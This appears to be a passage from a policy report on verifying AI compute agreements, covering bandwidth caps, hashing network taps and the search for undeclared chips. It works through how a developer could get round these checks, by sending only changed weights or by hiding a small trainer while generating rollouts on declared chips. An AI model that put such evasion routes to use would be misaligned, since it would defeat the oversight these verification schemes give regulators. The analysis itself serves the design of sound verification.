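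The cap would slow the delivery of new weights to the servers that generated rollouts. At 1 MB/s, sending all 212 GB would take two and a half days. If the trainer sent only the values that had changed, and these were 2 percent of the total, as in Fireworks AI's example, the transfer would take 70 minutes, or about three of the run's 25-minute steps. The run's software accepted rollouts up to eight steps old, so a limit of 1 MB/s might hardly slow such a run. At 125 KB/s, the same transfer would take more than nine hours, or 22 steps, which is well over the eight-step limit and would hurt the run. These transfer times are calculated.

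Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that reinforcement learning and LoRA may get around a cap and leave the question to later work. The cap could still obstruct pretraining new base models.

Network taps could close some of this gap by recording what passes through a cable as well as how much. A verifier could then rerun a sample of the recorded questions on another cluster and check that the declared model gives the same answers. If the rollouts came from a model that kept changing, the answers would not match.

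*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash, and the owner cannot substitute other data without changing the hash. The April version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

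Deploying such devices widely would take longer. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about manufacturing at scale and whether optical signals stay strong enough after a tap splits them. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo's own status report rates the work on tap installation, physical security and audits as "not on track".

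### Chips outside the agreement

Caps and taps affect only chips that the owner has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Reinforcement learning makes the search harder, because an owner could hide only the trainer and generate the rollouts on declared chips. A trainer with 128 chips, like INTELLECT-3's, would draw about 180 kW at 1.4 kW per chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities only above 10 MW, more than 50 times as much.
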